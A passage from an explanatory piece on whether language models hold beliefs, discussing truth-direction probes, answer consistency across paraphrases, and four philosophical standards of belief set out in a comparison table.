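Other results are more favourable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), however, found that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and fail when judging a statement requires intermediate steps. Early layers also seem to capture surface features of the text, so probing the wrong layer could make a stable representation look dependent on wording.

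To connect these findings with changed answers, a researcher could record both the model's answer and the probe's reading for every paraphrase. If the probe shows Edinburgh as true under both wordings but the answer changes to London, the model has kept the representation but not used it to answer. If the reading changes with the answer, the representation itself depends on the wording, which makes a much stronger case that the model lacks the belief.

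### Which facts meet which standard

| Standard | What meets it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under every wording tested | 29.5% of ParaRel facts for BERT-large; 25.0% of SimpleQA and 58.5% of TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1 | The model may not use the fact for anything else |
| Most of the dispositions of a believer, apart from feelings | Probably the facts with high neighbourhood scores in Xu and colleagues' four models | A high score may only show familiarity with the subject |
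| One degree of belief predicts many decisions | The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested | The test did not cover recall of simple facts |
| An accurate, coherent, uniform representation that the model uses | No model clearly; simple factual recall comes closest | Probes give conflicting results across wordings |

When a model gets an obscure fact right under only some wordings, it meets none of the four standards for believing that fact, though many such cases would qualify as in-between beliefs. The small models that Hase and colleagues tested fall short of the standards on most facts.

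Some of the remaining disagreement is only about the word "belief". Suppose everyone accepts that a model names Edinburgh under nine wordings out of ten, infers that Redpath died in Scotland, and corrects its wrong answer when asked to reconsider. An interpretationist may call this a belief, while someone who follows Schwitzgebel may say it falls between believing and not believing. The two can still make the same predictions about what the model will do, so no further paraphrase test could settle their disagreement.

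The representational account adds the testable claim that the model relies on one internal state to give the nine correct answers. Testing this could help a developer decide how to fix the wrong tenth answer. If the state is present when the model gives that answer, better retrieval could correct it. If the state is absent, the model may have to learn the fact again.
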